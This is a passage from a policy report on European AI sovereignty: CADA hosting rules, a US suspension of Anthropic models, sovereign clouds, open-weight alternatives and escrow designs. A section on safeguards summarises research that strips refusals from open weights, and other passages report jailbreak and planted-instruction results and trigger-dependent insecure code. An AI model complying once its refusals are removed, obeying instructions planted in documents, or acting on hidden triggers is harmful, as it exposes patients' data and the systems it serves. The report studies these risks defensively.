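| Provider-run sovereign region | Provider's local staff or software | Hours to days | Local staff, usually on the parent company's orders |
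| Cloud run by a local partner | Partner | When the partner installs it | Partner; the developer can withhold updates |
| Disconnected deployment | Customer, if it has the tools | Days to weeks | Customer |
| Locally run open-weight model | Customer, if it chooses to | When the customer finds and installs one | Customer, for its own copy only |

### Does sharing jailbreaks with Washington break CADA?

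To end the June suspension, Anthropic promised the US government that it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, share the safeguards it builds in response, and let officials see its threat reports before publication. It also promised to take part in the software vulnerability clearinghouse that President Trump created by executive order on 2 June.

These promises seem to clash with CADA's level 1 guarantee, which Inside Global Tech (2026) summarises as the provider not being required to report unexploited vulnerabilities to foreign authorities. The full wording is narrower in some ways and broader in others. The provider must guarantee, with support from "independent sources", that no "existing laws and practices" in its home country "require the cloud computing service provider to report information on software vulnerabilities" before anyone is known to have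 exploited them.

The clause covers compulsory reporting, but Anthropic's reporting was voluntary. The Commission may have been thinking of countries such as China, which since 2021 has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within two days. The clause also applies to the cloud provider. On Bedrock, that is Amazon, which isn't bound by Anthropic's promises. If a public body bought directly from Anthropic, Anthropic might be the provider.

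A jailbreak may also not count as a "software vulnerability", since nobody has settled whether a model's weights are software under CADA. The clearinghouse is a more serious problem, because it presumably handles ordinary software flaws. If Fable 5 finds a flaw in a French company's product and Anthropic passes it on, American officials may know about it before anyone has exploited it, which the Commission wants to prevent.

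The best argument for a conflict is that the word "practices" seems broad enough to cover pressure on a company to report. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose its licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises, so Anthropic would risk its foreign customers by refusing to report and has little real choice.

The promises probably don't breach the clause, because they bind Anthropic and are formally voluntary. But a sceptical auditor could use the June episode as evidence against an American provider's guarantee. The clause applies at levels 1 to 3, but providers assess themselves at level 1, so auditors would check it only at levels 2 and 3. Level 4 has no such clause because it excludes foreign-controlled providers. Governments could still change the wording. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Ireland aims to submit a progress report on the proposal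 by the end of the year, during its presidency of the Council.

### Who should hold the off switch?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of receiving the June order. That speed would be very valuable if a model turned out to be seriously dangerous, for example because someone had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic thinks people will probably find such jailbreaks eventually. A developer could then switch off its own service while it worked on a fix, but not disconnected copies.

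The June order is also the best argument against a remote switch. It led Anthropic to cut off hundreds of millions of people over a finding the company considered minor. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" for such a reason and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, but wants Congress to create that power by law, with a transparent and fair process. Foreign customers would have even more reason to ask for that, since they have no vote in American elections.

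CADA's rules against remote tampering and foreign disruption, which apply from level 2, make no exception for safety recalls. Under the AI Act, the Commission can tell a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and fine it for refusing, but a foreign developer couldn't remotely switch off the copies in Europe's own level 2 clouds. The local hosts would have to do it, so they would need a legal or contractual duty to act quickly.

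The ability to switch off a model remotely is most useful where many anonymous people can use the model. On a public service, a method of bypassing the safeguards can spread to thousands of attackers in a day. A ministry running the model on a disconnected network may have 500 vetted users, so switching off its copy would prevent little misuse and might stop essential work.

Vetting the staff doesn't help if an AI agent starts breaking into systems on its own initiative, and a disconnected agent could still damage the ministry's internal network. Someone in the building would have to notice and be willing to switch the agent off, even if the ministry's work depended on it.

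## Do the requirements push users towards less capable or less protected models?

A ministry can control when a model is shut down only if a vendor is willing to supply that model. Developers usually release their best models through ordinary clouds first, and some of those models never reach a sovereign cloud. A hosting rule can therefore leave users with a less capable model, even though they have more control over it.

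### What a buyer can get

The table lists the main sovereign offerings, with the date of the announcement behind each entry.

| Offering | Models | Date | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family | September 2026 | AWS's German subsidiaries |
| AWS AI Factories | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku; Fable in some countries; OpenAI models | December 2026 | AWS, in the customer's data centre |
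| Microsoft Foundry, EU data zone | Mistral Large 4, among others | October 2026 | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Foundry Local on Azure Local | Models from Microsoft's catalogue, or the customer's own | November 2026 | Customer, with or without a network link |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Gemini | August 2025 | Cleared local staff |
| OpenAI for Germany | OpenAI models for public bodies | September 2025, for launch in 2026 | SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud, on Microsoft's software |
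| Mistral Large 4, self-hosted | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Customer |

Gemma 4 became the first open-weight model family in AWS's European cloud in late September, ahead of the Mistral and OpenAI models promised in May, according to 최 (2026), in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*. The largest version offered has 31 billion parameters. Dina (2026) notes in *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop* that Amazon's own Quick assistant was not on the cloud's service list that month.

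Also in September, AWS added a frontier model to GovCloud, its separate cloud for American government work, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026). GovCloud also has its own login system and staffing rules, so isolation alone can't explain why AWS announced only less capable models for Europe.

The choice widened on 2 December, when AWS began to offer Claude inside customers' own data centres. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and runs the equipment. A group of government agencies can share one site. OpenAI's models are also joining the service, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that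 Fable is available only in a limited number of regions.

The arrangement is good for confidentiality but does much less for continuity. AWS says its hardware prevents anyone, including its own staff, from reading the customer's data, though Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no independent test of that claim. Cornelißen also notes that neither company describes a way to run the site without a network connection or says that customers may keep the weights. If the US government repeated its June order, AWS, as the operator, would presumably switch the model off, even though the machines were on the customer's premises.

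Microsoft leaves more of the work to the customer. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced support for large models on sites with no cloud connection, and it expanded the range on 20 October. Much of that expansion was still in preview or rolling out in phases, according to Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026). Foundry Local, the part that runs models, became generally available on 17 November. Microsoft did not name any models in that announcement, but the catalogue for a smaller edition, which runs on ordinary computers, includes the open-weight families GPT OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Phi (Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local*).

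Google is the main exception, because it supplies Gemini, a closed model, to sites with no link to its network.

### Why the choice is narrower

Part of the reason is hardware. The AI servers that AWS announced in May for customers of its European cloud use Nvidia's L4 chip, as Fröhlich and Söldner reported. At one byte per parameter, the largest Gemma 4 model fits on two of these chips, which have 24 gigabytes of memory each. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters. It uses only about 52 billion of them for any one token, but the servers must hold them all because the next token may need different ones. Holding them takes at least 42 L4 chips, or six of the largest of these servers, before counting the memory for users' conversations. AWS may run its own model service on better chips, but it has to spread their cost over far fewer customers than in an ordinary region.

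Developers also set conditions. Amazon says AWS had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could put Claude in customers' buildings. The Fable models come with extra rules on log retention and safety review wherever AWS sells them. Some of the gap would therefore exist even without hosting laws.

CADA would change little for most public buyers, because a regional endpoint with a frontier model can meet level 1. It would mainly affect buyers who need a higher level, especially level 3 or 4, where an American company could not run the service.

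### How far behind are the alternatives?

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI model's changes to its code. Microsoft (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 19.7%, which Mistral calls the highest score of any open-weight model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%.

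Other comparisons suggest a smaller gap. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, at the start of December (Moore, 2026, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*). Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Each month of delay in adding a new model to a sovereign catalogue therefore puts the catalogue a little over one point further behind the best score. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, which would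 be three or four points at that pace.

Epoch's estimate of three months makes the gap look much smaller than 19.7% against 49.1% does. The estimate averages over many benchmarks, including easy tasks that both kinds of model can do, so it probably understates the gap on the hardest work. It is also more than a year old and covers the best open models from any country, so a buyer who can get only Gemma 4, or who refuses Chinese models, will be further behind.

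### When the gap matters for safety

A more capable model would add little safety to the Lyon hospital's letter summaries, which a small one can probably handle.

Finding software flaws is different, because defenders compete with attackers who may have better tools. Suppose the hospital's software has 100 flaws. A weaker model finds 30 and a stronger one finds 60, and the hospital fixes everything its own model finds. The number of flaws left for an attacker depends on how much the two models' findings overlap, and the table gives the two extremes.

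| Hospital's model | Attacker's model | Flaws left for the attacker if the models find flaws independently | Flaws left if the stronger model finds everything the weaker one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 21 | 0 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 42 | 30 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 12 | 0 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 24 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, and real models probably fall between the two extremes. In both columns, the hospital is worst off when it has the weaker model and the attacker has the stronger one. A hospital that accepts a weaker model for sovereignty therefore relies more on the safeguards that keep attackers from using the stronger one.

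Developers offer their strongest security models selectively. OpenAI (2026) reports that eligible AWS customers have been able to use GPT-6 Cyber since 1 December, and Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to chosen partners. A defender who insists on running everything locally can't get either model through these channels. Mistral markets Large 4 to such defenders and says the model leads open-weight models in defensive security.

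A ministry can use an American model to check its software without putting all its data in a foreign cloud. Much of that software is open source, so sending the code to the model reveals little. A hosting rule would forbid this if it covered all of the ministry's AI use rather than only sensitive data.

A weaker model also has advantages, because it gives a dishonest employee less help with an attack and is a less valuable target for thieves. If the model is open-weight, the only weights worth stealing are those the host has trained further, which might have memorised parts of patients' letters.

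### What happens to the safeguards

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals with surprisingly little work. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with essentially no training. They gave a model harmful and harmless requests and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to refusing. They then edited the weights so that the model could no longer use that direction. The edited model complied with harmful requests and kept nearly all its other abilities. The method worked on all 13 open-weight models they tried, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

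In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model by training it further, using one chip and less than $200.

These results are evidence against releasing dangerous models with open weights, but they are little evidence against hosting them locally, because an attacker can download Mistral Large 4 whether or not the hospital runs it. A hosting rule could still raise the risk indirectly if, to meet government demand, developers publish weights they would otherwise have kept private. This is plausible, since Mistral already advertises Large 4 as a way to get sovereign AI.

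The hospital itself loses some protection, because it has to supply its own classifiers. In its November announcement, Microsoft (2026) described guardrails for Foundry Local as a preview feature, with the customer choosing the filtering model. A busy hospital might well put off setting them up.

The host is also responsible for updates. According to Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?*, Foundry Local keeps a list of supported models in step with Microsoft's catalogue, so connected customers can at least see what is new. The host must also patch the serving software and check downloaded files, since some older formats for storing weights can run hidden code when opened.

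In return, nobody abroad can switch the model off or secretly change it, and the hospital keeps all the logs.

### The best open models are Chinese

Mistral trained Large 4 in Europe, on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own data centres. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model still trails the best Chinese open models. Mistral claims the top open-weight score on FrontierCode 2.0. Both claims may be true, because FrontierCode 2.0 is only one test.

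When a hospital runs a Chinese model on a server in Lyon, patients' letters go only where the hospital's own software sends them, so the worry is how the model behaves rather than that it will send data to China. In September 2025, the US government's CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. At the hospital, a patient's letter might contain an instruction to email out the appointment list.

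CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in American models looking better, and the models it tested are now old. But a host can and should repeat such tests on its own copy before using it. The copy also stays the same after testing, unlike a cloud model, which the vendor may update at any time.

Testing is less likely to catch behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe flaws up to 50% more often when a request mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental effect of training. A hospital that tested the model only on medical letters would not have found this problem.

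China's government may also control the supply of Chinese models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

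The draft does nearly the reverse of Washington's June order, which cut off remote access. A French company could still send prompts to a restricted Chinese model in China, but the developer would need permission to install that model in France. That would hurt sovereign hosting in particular, because it depends on getting a local copy.

Open models that are already public would stay available, but access to unreleased ones is less certain. If Beijing treats a new release as an export, even simplified licensing would let officials delay or refuse it. A European host that relies on Chinese open models might then wait longer for replacements.

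### Does buying "sovereign" end the dependence?

OpenAI for Germany is an example of the rearranged dependence that Meinhardt and colleagues found in American companies' sovereign products. The operator is German, but the model comes from OpenAI and the cloud software from Microsoft. A German ministry gains an operator it can sue in a German court, but it still needs OpenAI and Microsoft for new models and software.

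Meinhardt and colleagues also point out that the strongest rivals to these companies are American, so changing vendor doesn't remove the political risk. A supplier may also leave for commercial reasons. OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, its planned British data centre project, without any order from the US government. Customers of OpenAI's national programmes can adapt the models to local needs but can't inspect or change the underlying systems.

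The vendors answer that buyers need control over particular things, not complete independence. Microsoft calls sovereignty "a continuum of control" across data, models, infrastructure, operations and connectivity. In a sponsored presentation, Mustafa Isik, who leads sovereign cloud technology at AWS, divides it into control over data and over operations (Help Net Security, *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*, 2026). OpenAI argues that most countries can't realistically build their own frontier models and should aim for well-adapted access to someone else's.

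OpenAI is probably right about most countries. Isik's two categories are useful, but neither directly covers which government can give AWS orders. According to Frontier Research, AWS scheduled an exercise for 24 October to isolate its European cloud from its global network. Such a drill can show that the cloud keeps running without that connection, but not what AWS would do if an American official told it to withdraw a model. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any orders to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that American law still applies to those services.

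Meinhardt and colleagues advise governments to prefer products that widen their choices without losing access to frontier models, and they name open-source AI as one way to do this. Once a host has downloaded an open-weight model, it can keep running that version without the vendor, within the terms of the licence. Cornelißen reports that Mistral's licence for Large 4 is free unless the user sells model hosting. A ministry can run the model itself, but a French cloud company that wants to host it for ten ministries presumably needs a deal with Mistral.

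## Which designs keep local control and shared security expertise?

A ministry that runs Mistral Large 4 itself has to find its own security staff. If it rents a frontier model instead, it benefits from the vendor's security staff, but the vendor's government gains some power over the service. Several designs try to give customers some local control and some shared security expertise.

### Keys that only the customer holds

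Cloud companies encrypt stored data but usually hold the keys too, so a court can order them to hand over both. A customer can instead keep the top key in its own hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a key without revealing it. If the Lyon hospital did this, the cloud would encrypt each stored letter with a separate key, then have the hospital's box encrypt that key. To open a letter, the cloud would have to send the letter's encrypted key back to the box, and the hospital could refuse to decrypt it. An American court could then get only scrambled text from the company.

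CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* (2026) lists an external key store among the controls AWS offers. Microsoft made a similar product generally available for some services in October, according to Frontier Research.

The design protects stored letters and logs, but the box has to release a key each time the model reads a letter. Without confidential computing, an agency could try to make the company copy letters at that moment, so new letters are less protected than old ones.

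Holding the encryption key doesn't protect a customer from being cut off, and it adds another way for the service to fail. If the cloud works 99.9% of the time and the hospital's key server works 99.5% of the time, the letters are unavailable for about 52 hours a year instead of 9. A customer that loses its key also loses its data.

The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records sworn testimony that American cloud companies gave on 13 May. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said Microsoft can't supply data when the key is in the customer's vault. No public court case seems to have tested that claim. Neither Microsoft nor AWS could say what share of its customers hold their own keys.

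CADA doesn't treat such keys as a substitute for European hosting. The European Commission suggests that auditors ask for proof that even encrypted data stay in the Union unless the public body approves a transfer.

### Clouds run by a local partner

S3NS, which runs Google's software in France, is probably the most advanced partner cloud. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, while Google owns about 5% and has an observer's seat with no vote or veto. Google places each update on a quarantine server, and S3NS decides when to install it. Only S3NS employees operate the service, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*. About 30 S3NS services gained SecNumCloud certification in December 2025.

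Security expertise flows mostly from Google to S3NS. S3NS gets Google's fixes without paying for the research behind them, but Google can't look inside S3NS, so Thales has to find intruders itself.

Customers can already rent Nvidia H100 chips from S3NS, according to Futurum Group's *S3NS & Sovereignty*. Google told the French inquiry that its AI services, presumably including Gemini, would follow by the end of 2026.

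The other partner clouds are less advanced. Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini own, didn't yet have SecNumCloud certification in May. In Germany, Delos Cloud had two operations centres running by January, but its data centres were still in final preparation around mid-year, BTW Media reported. Thales and Google are also building a German service, which should reach general availability by the end of 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK.

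The American supplier can't simply switch off a partner cloud, but it can stop sending updates. Google told the Assemblée nationale that Thales has publicly promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if that happens. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, thought the risks would take half-years to become serious. But Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, cited an ANSSI estimate that attackers find and exploit an unpatched flaw within five days on average, and other experts had told her 24 hours.

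These estimates are compatible. Limantour explained that attackers usually have to chain many small steps, so defenders can often block one of them without a patch. But unpatched flaws accumulate. Suppose two serious flaws appear each month, and each gives attackers a 0.5% chance of breaking in each month it stays open. The chance of at least one break-in after n months is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, or about 6% after three months, 19% after six and 54% after twelve. The numbers are invented, but under any similar assumptions the risk would grow faster than the time elapsed, so a promise of twelve months is much harder to keep than one of six.

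None of the three clouds seems to have published a test in which it ran for months without its American supplier.

In November 2025 Delos signed an agreement with Microsoft to maintain service if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reports that Delos and Bleu also agreed to help each other in extreme situations such as military conflict or cyberattacks. Such help would be more useful after a fire in Germany than after a faulty Microsoft update, because both clouds run Microsoft's software.

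### Code or weights in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party keeps a copy of something and releases it only if agreed events occur. Software buyers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's bankruptcy.

Cloud companies now make similar promises about political orders. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would store a backup of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use it if necessary. Google told the French inquiry that it would give customers access to its code if it had to interrupt its services, though customers would need engineers who could run it. AWS keeps a replica of its source code in its European Sovereign Cloud and says it has trained local engineers to maintain it. AWS also promises 12 months' notice before ending services there, but a political order could take effect the day it arrives, as Lutnick's letter did.

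Outsiders can't easily use source code alone, because they also need build tools, security certificates and people who know the system. Customers should ask the escrow agent to build and start the software from the stored copy about once a year. Microsoft and Google don't seem to have published any such test.

Escrowed model weights would be easier to use, since the recipient needs only chips and serving software. No leading developer seems to have announced an escrow for its best model. In one possible design, an agent would store the encrypted weights, and the developer, the ministry and a Swiss notary would each hold a share of the key. Any two shares would be enough to decrypt the weights. If each party has a 1% chance per year of losing its share to a thief, the chance that thieves get at least two shares is about 0.03% per year. If each has a 5% chance of being unreachable when needed,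 the chance that fewer than two can act is about 0.7%.

Weight escrow would protect well against the developer's bankruptcy but poorly against an export order. Depositing closed weights in Switzerland is almost certainly an export, so the developer would have to do it before any order arrives. An order like the one in June would also cover releasing the weights from escrow, so a notary with American clients might refuse to release them.

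### A second model, ready and rehearsed

The customer can also keep a second supplier's model ready. DORA already requires banks to test exit plans for important functions, and backups with a second provider helped the pension fund UniSuper recover in 2024.

The hospital could remove the patients' names from 300 old letters that mention an allergy and run the spare model on the letters. If the model includes every allergy, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, because a model that missed 1% would pass the test only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model changes, and work with the spare for a day every few months to find expired passwords and missing permissions.

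A customer who wants a separate sovereign cloud as a fallback has to set up the accounts, permissions and data copies before an emergency. AWS says that login credentials don't carry over between its ordinary cloud and its European sovereign cloud, and that its automatic copying of data between regions doesn't work across the two.

A rehearsed switch to a second model is inexpensive and covers an order against one developer, a broken safety filter or a model that the vendor retires. It doesn't help if both models run in the same cloud and that cloud fails, or if the US government restricts several American developers at once. No order has yet covered every American model. The June suspension was a partial test, since Anthropic's older models stayed available and customers who could switch to them lost little.

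### Data embassies

Estonia, which borders Russia and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, signed a treaty with Luxembourg in 2017 to create the first data embassy. Estonia keeps copies of important state records, such as its population and land registers, on its own servers in a Luxembourg government data centre. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the space that holds these servers or seize anything in it without Estonia's consent. The treaty grants this immunity because the ordinary rules for diplomatic buildings weren't written for data centres.

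A data embassy protects against invasion and disasters at home, and it avoids the last-minute data transfer that Ukraine had to make in 2022. However, the owner depends on the host country's good faith and on the cables between the two countries. Estonia tested the idea in 2014 by moving two public services to Microsoft's cloud, but as far as is publicly known it has never had to run the state from Luxembourg.

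Estonia could easily keep a copy of an open-weight model in its data embassy in Luxembourg. To run the model in an emergency, it would also need AI chips there. Those chips would sit idle in peacetime unless Estonia used both sites every day, which would also test the Luxembourg site. Closed weights would be harder to keep there, because the embassy would be one more place to guard and might need an American export licence.

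CADA would leave room for a data embassy in another EU country. But from level 2, a cloud provider's backup and disaster recovery sites must also be in the EU, so an embassy outside the EU would have to be a government's own project.

### Letting security logs cross borders

A localization law could exempt the logs that security analysts need. In CADA, the Commission seems to allow exporting them in one criterion and forbid it in another. At levels 2 and 3, telemetry may leave the Union if the public body explicitly requires it. But the ban on exporting data generated by a service has no such exception, and its suggested audit evidence includes logs and telemetry. An auditor would probably apply the stricter rule.

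A useful exception to sovereign hosting requirements could be narrow, covering the time and network address of each login, a coded account name, and fingerprints of malicious files, but not prompts or answers. Only named security teams would receive the data, and they would have to delete it after 90 days.

Governments could also keep the logs in each country and use detection rules written by foreign specialists. Local machines would run the rules, and local staff would investigate any matches. This would catch most known attack methods, but it would miss the thief who used the Lyon accountant's password in three countries, because the logins looked fairly normal in each country's log.

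Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, monitors and controls the telemetry that leaves the Delos cloud, according to european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*. Microsoft is instead trying to bring experts in through a programme called Data Guardian. Staff who live in Europe oversee some of its engineers' remote connections, and a tamper-evident record shows what the engineers did. Frontier Research reports that Microsoft is introducing this in phases. Data Guardian could have the same weakness as the Pentagon's "digital escorts" if the overseers don't understand the engineers' commands. Nobody seems to have published a test of either system during a real attack.

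### Recognising trusted countries

CADA's level 3 would allow foreign-owned providers from countries that the Commission recognises as "associated". The proposal circulated by the Council of the European Union sets two conditions that are important for AI. A recognised country must have no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technologies, and it must not control providers in ways that conflict with EU rules on government access to non-personal data. After the June order, it is hard to see how the United States could meet the first condition.

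Britain, Japan and South Korea have the required EU data protection decisions. But all three have export controls and can impose their own sanctions, and the conditions seem to cover such measures unless EU or national law in Europe accepts them. The Commission would have to interpret the conditions generously or leave the list almost empty.

Recognition would widen the choice of hosts but do little to share expertise, because the exception relaxes only the rule on foreign ownership. A Japanese provider would still have to use EU citizens in the Union and provide its technical support from there, so its specialists in Tokyo couldn't help. The Commission would also have to amend, suspend or repeal the recognition if the country stopped meeting the conditions. Buyers should plan for that possibility, since the EU's top court has already struck down two data agreements with the United States,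 in 2015 and 2020. CADA isn't law, so none of this has been tested.

The proposal also includes a EuroCloud Federation, in which public bodies could voluntarily share data centres and cloud services they own, at cost. A small country's ministry could then use a larger country's spare chips and round-the-clock security team without relying on a foreign-owned provider. Of the measures in CADA, this probably comes closest to combining local control with shared expertise, although "local" would then mean European.

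### Sovereign in name only, or too expensive?

A statement in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2406260133*, argues that partner clouds are sovereign in name only. It appears to come from the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry group. The statement objects that Delos still uses Microsoft's software, which outsiders can't check independently, and warns that personal data could leak through maintenance interfaces or telemetry without the government noticing.

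Official monitoring of outgoing telemetry addresses part of this problem, and Google says Thales can read the code that S3NS runs. But nobody can read that much code closely enough to rule out a hidden flaw, and the partner still needs the supplier for new versions. The objection is therefore strong on long-term dependence but much weaker on subpoenas and sudden cut-offs, where a partner cloud offers real protection.

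The opposite objection is that these designs cost too much for the protection they add. Google told the inquiry that S3NS took five years to produce a working service. Thales also needs a large team of engineers to handle the constant updates, and smaller companies could hardly afford such a team. De Bilbao called the probability of a kill switch "extremely low, even non-existent", and AWS cited a Dutch justice ministry study that found such events improbable. De Bilbao also said that Microsoft had never handed over a European public administration's data, and that it had handed over a private company's data in one case in the past three years.

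Lutnick's letter came thirty days after that hearing. It withdrew two AI models rather than a cloud service, so it doesn't refute the testimony about cloud services, but it makes the description "non-existent" hard to defend.

For many users, though, the objection about cost is right. If the hospital lost its model for 18 days and 100 doctors each spent an extra half hour a day on letters, the loss would be €54,000 at €60 an hour. A partner cloud that cost €60,000 a year more than an ordinary one wouldn't pay for itself through continuity alone, even if the model disappeared every year. A rehearsed fallback that cost €5,000 a year and reduced the loss to one day would pay for itself if such a cut-off happened about once a decade.

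### Three deployments

A hospital, a ministry and a national cyber-defence team could reasonably choose three different arrangements. The table shows an invented choice for each.

| Outcome | Hospital: small open-weight model at a shared European host | Ministry: Mistral Large 4 on hardware beyond any American company's control | Cyber-defence team: the strongest American model, used remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
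| Confidentiality of user data | Letters stay with the hospital and a host that has no foreign parent | No foreign company receives drafts; the ministry's own logs become a target | The vendor, and perhaps American agencies, can learn what the team is working on |
| Continuity of service | Two sites, plus a rehearsed second model | Nobody abroad can stop the current version | Access can end within hours; an open-weight model is the fallback |
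| Custody of weights | Public weights; only the hospital's fine-tuned version needs guarding | Public weights | The vendor keeps all the copies |
| Control of misuse | Known staff and a weak model, so the host's filters should be enough | The ministry has to supply filters and reviewers | The vendor monitors use, and the team vets its members |

Sharing a host with other hospitals suits this hospital mainly because a small model does the job. The hospital can avoid American law with little loss of quality, and it doesn't have to hire its own night shift of security analysts. If the allergy test showed that small models missed important details, a frontier model would be safer for patients, even with some legal exposure. The hospital could then use a regional endpoint, keep its own encryption keys for stored letters, and choose a system that checks for misuse without showing anyone the text.

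The ministry uses its assistant to draft positions for trade talks with Washington. The US government would badly want to read those drafts, and it has power over American vendors. Customer-held keys and a provider's sovereign region would both leave the drafts within an American company's reach, so the ministry needs its own servers or a partner cloud. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which means two standard eight-chip servers. The ministry should also delete its logs quickly, because a successful intruder or a curious minister could use them to see what every official had asked. If the assistant only answered letters from the public, an ordinary regional endpoint would be enough.

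The cyber-defence team looks for flaws in software that hospitals and power stations use. Developers don't supply their strongest security models, such as Mythos 5, for the team to run itself, so it should apply to two developers for access and rehearse with an open-weight fallback model.

In the earlier invented example, the stronger model found 60 flaws and the weaker local model found 30. If the team loses the stronger model for 18 days a year and uses the local one meanwhile, it averages about 58.5 flaws, nearly twice what it would find with the local model alone. But a cut-off might well come during a political crisis, when the team would need the stronger model most.

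The team can limit what it reveals by sending the model open-source code and malware samples while keeping the list of unpatched French systems on its own machines. Even so, a vendor such as Anthropic may pass the flaws its model finds to the US government's vulnerability clearinghouse. Under CADA, the team would probably have to rely on the exception for cases where no recognised service can do the job. If an open-weight model became as good at this work, the team would have much less reason to accept these risks.
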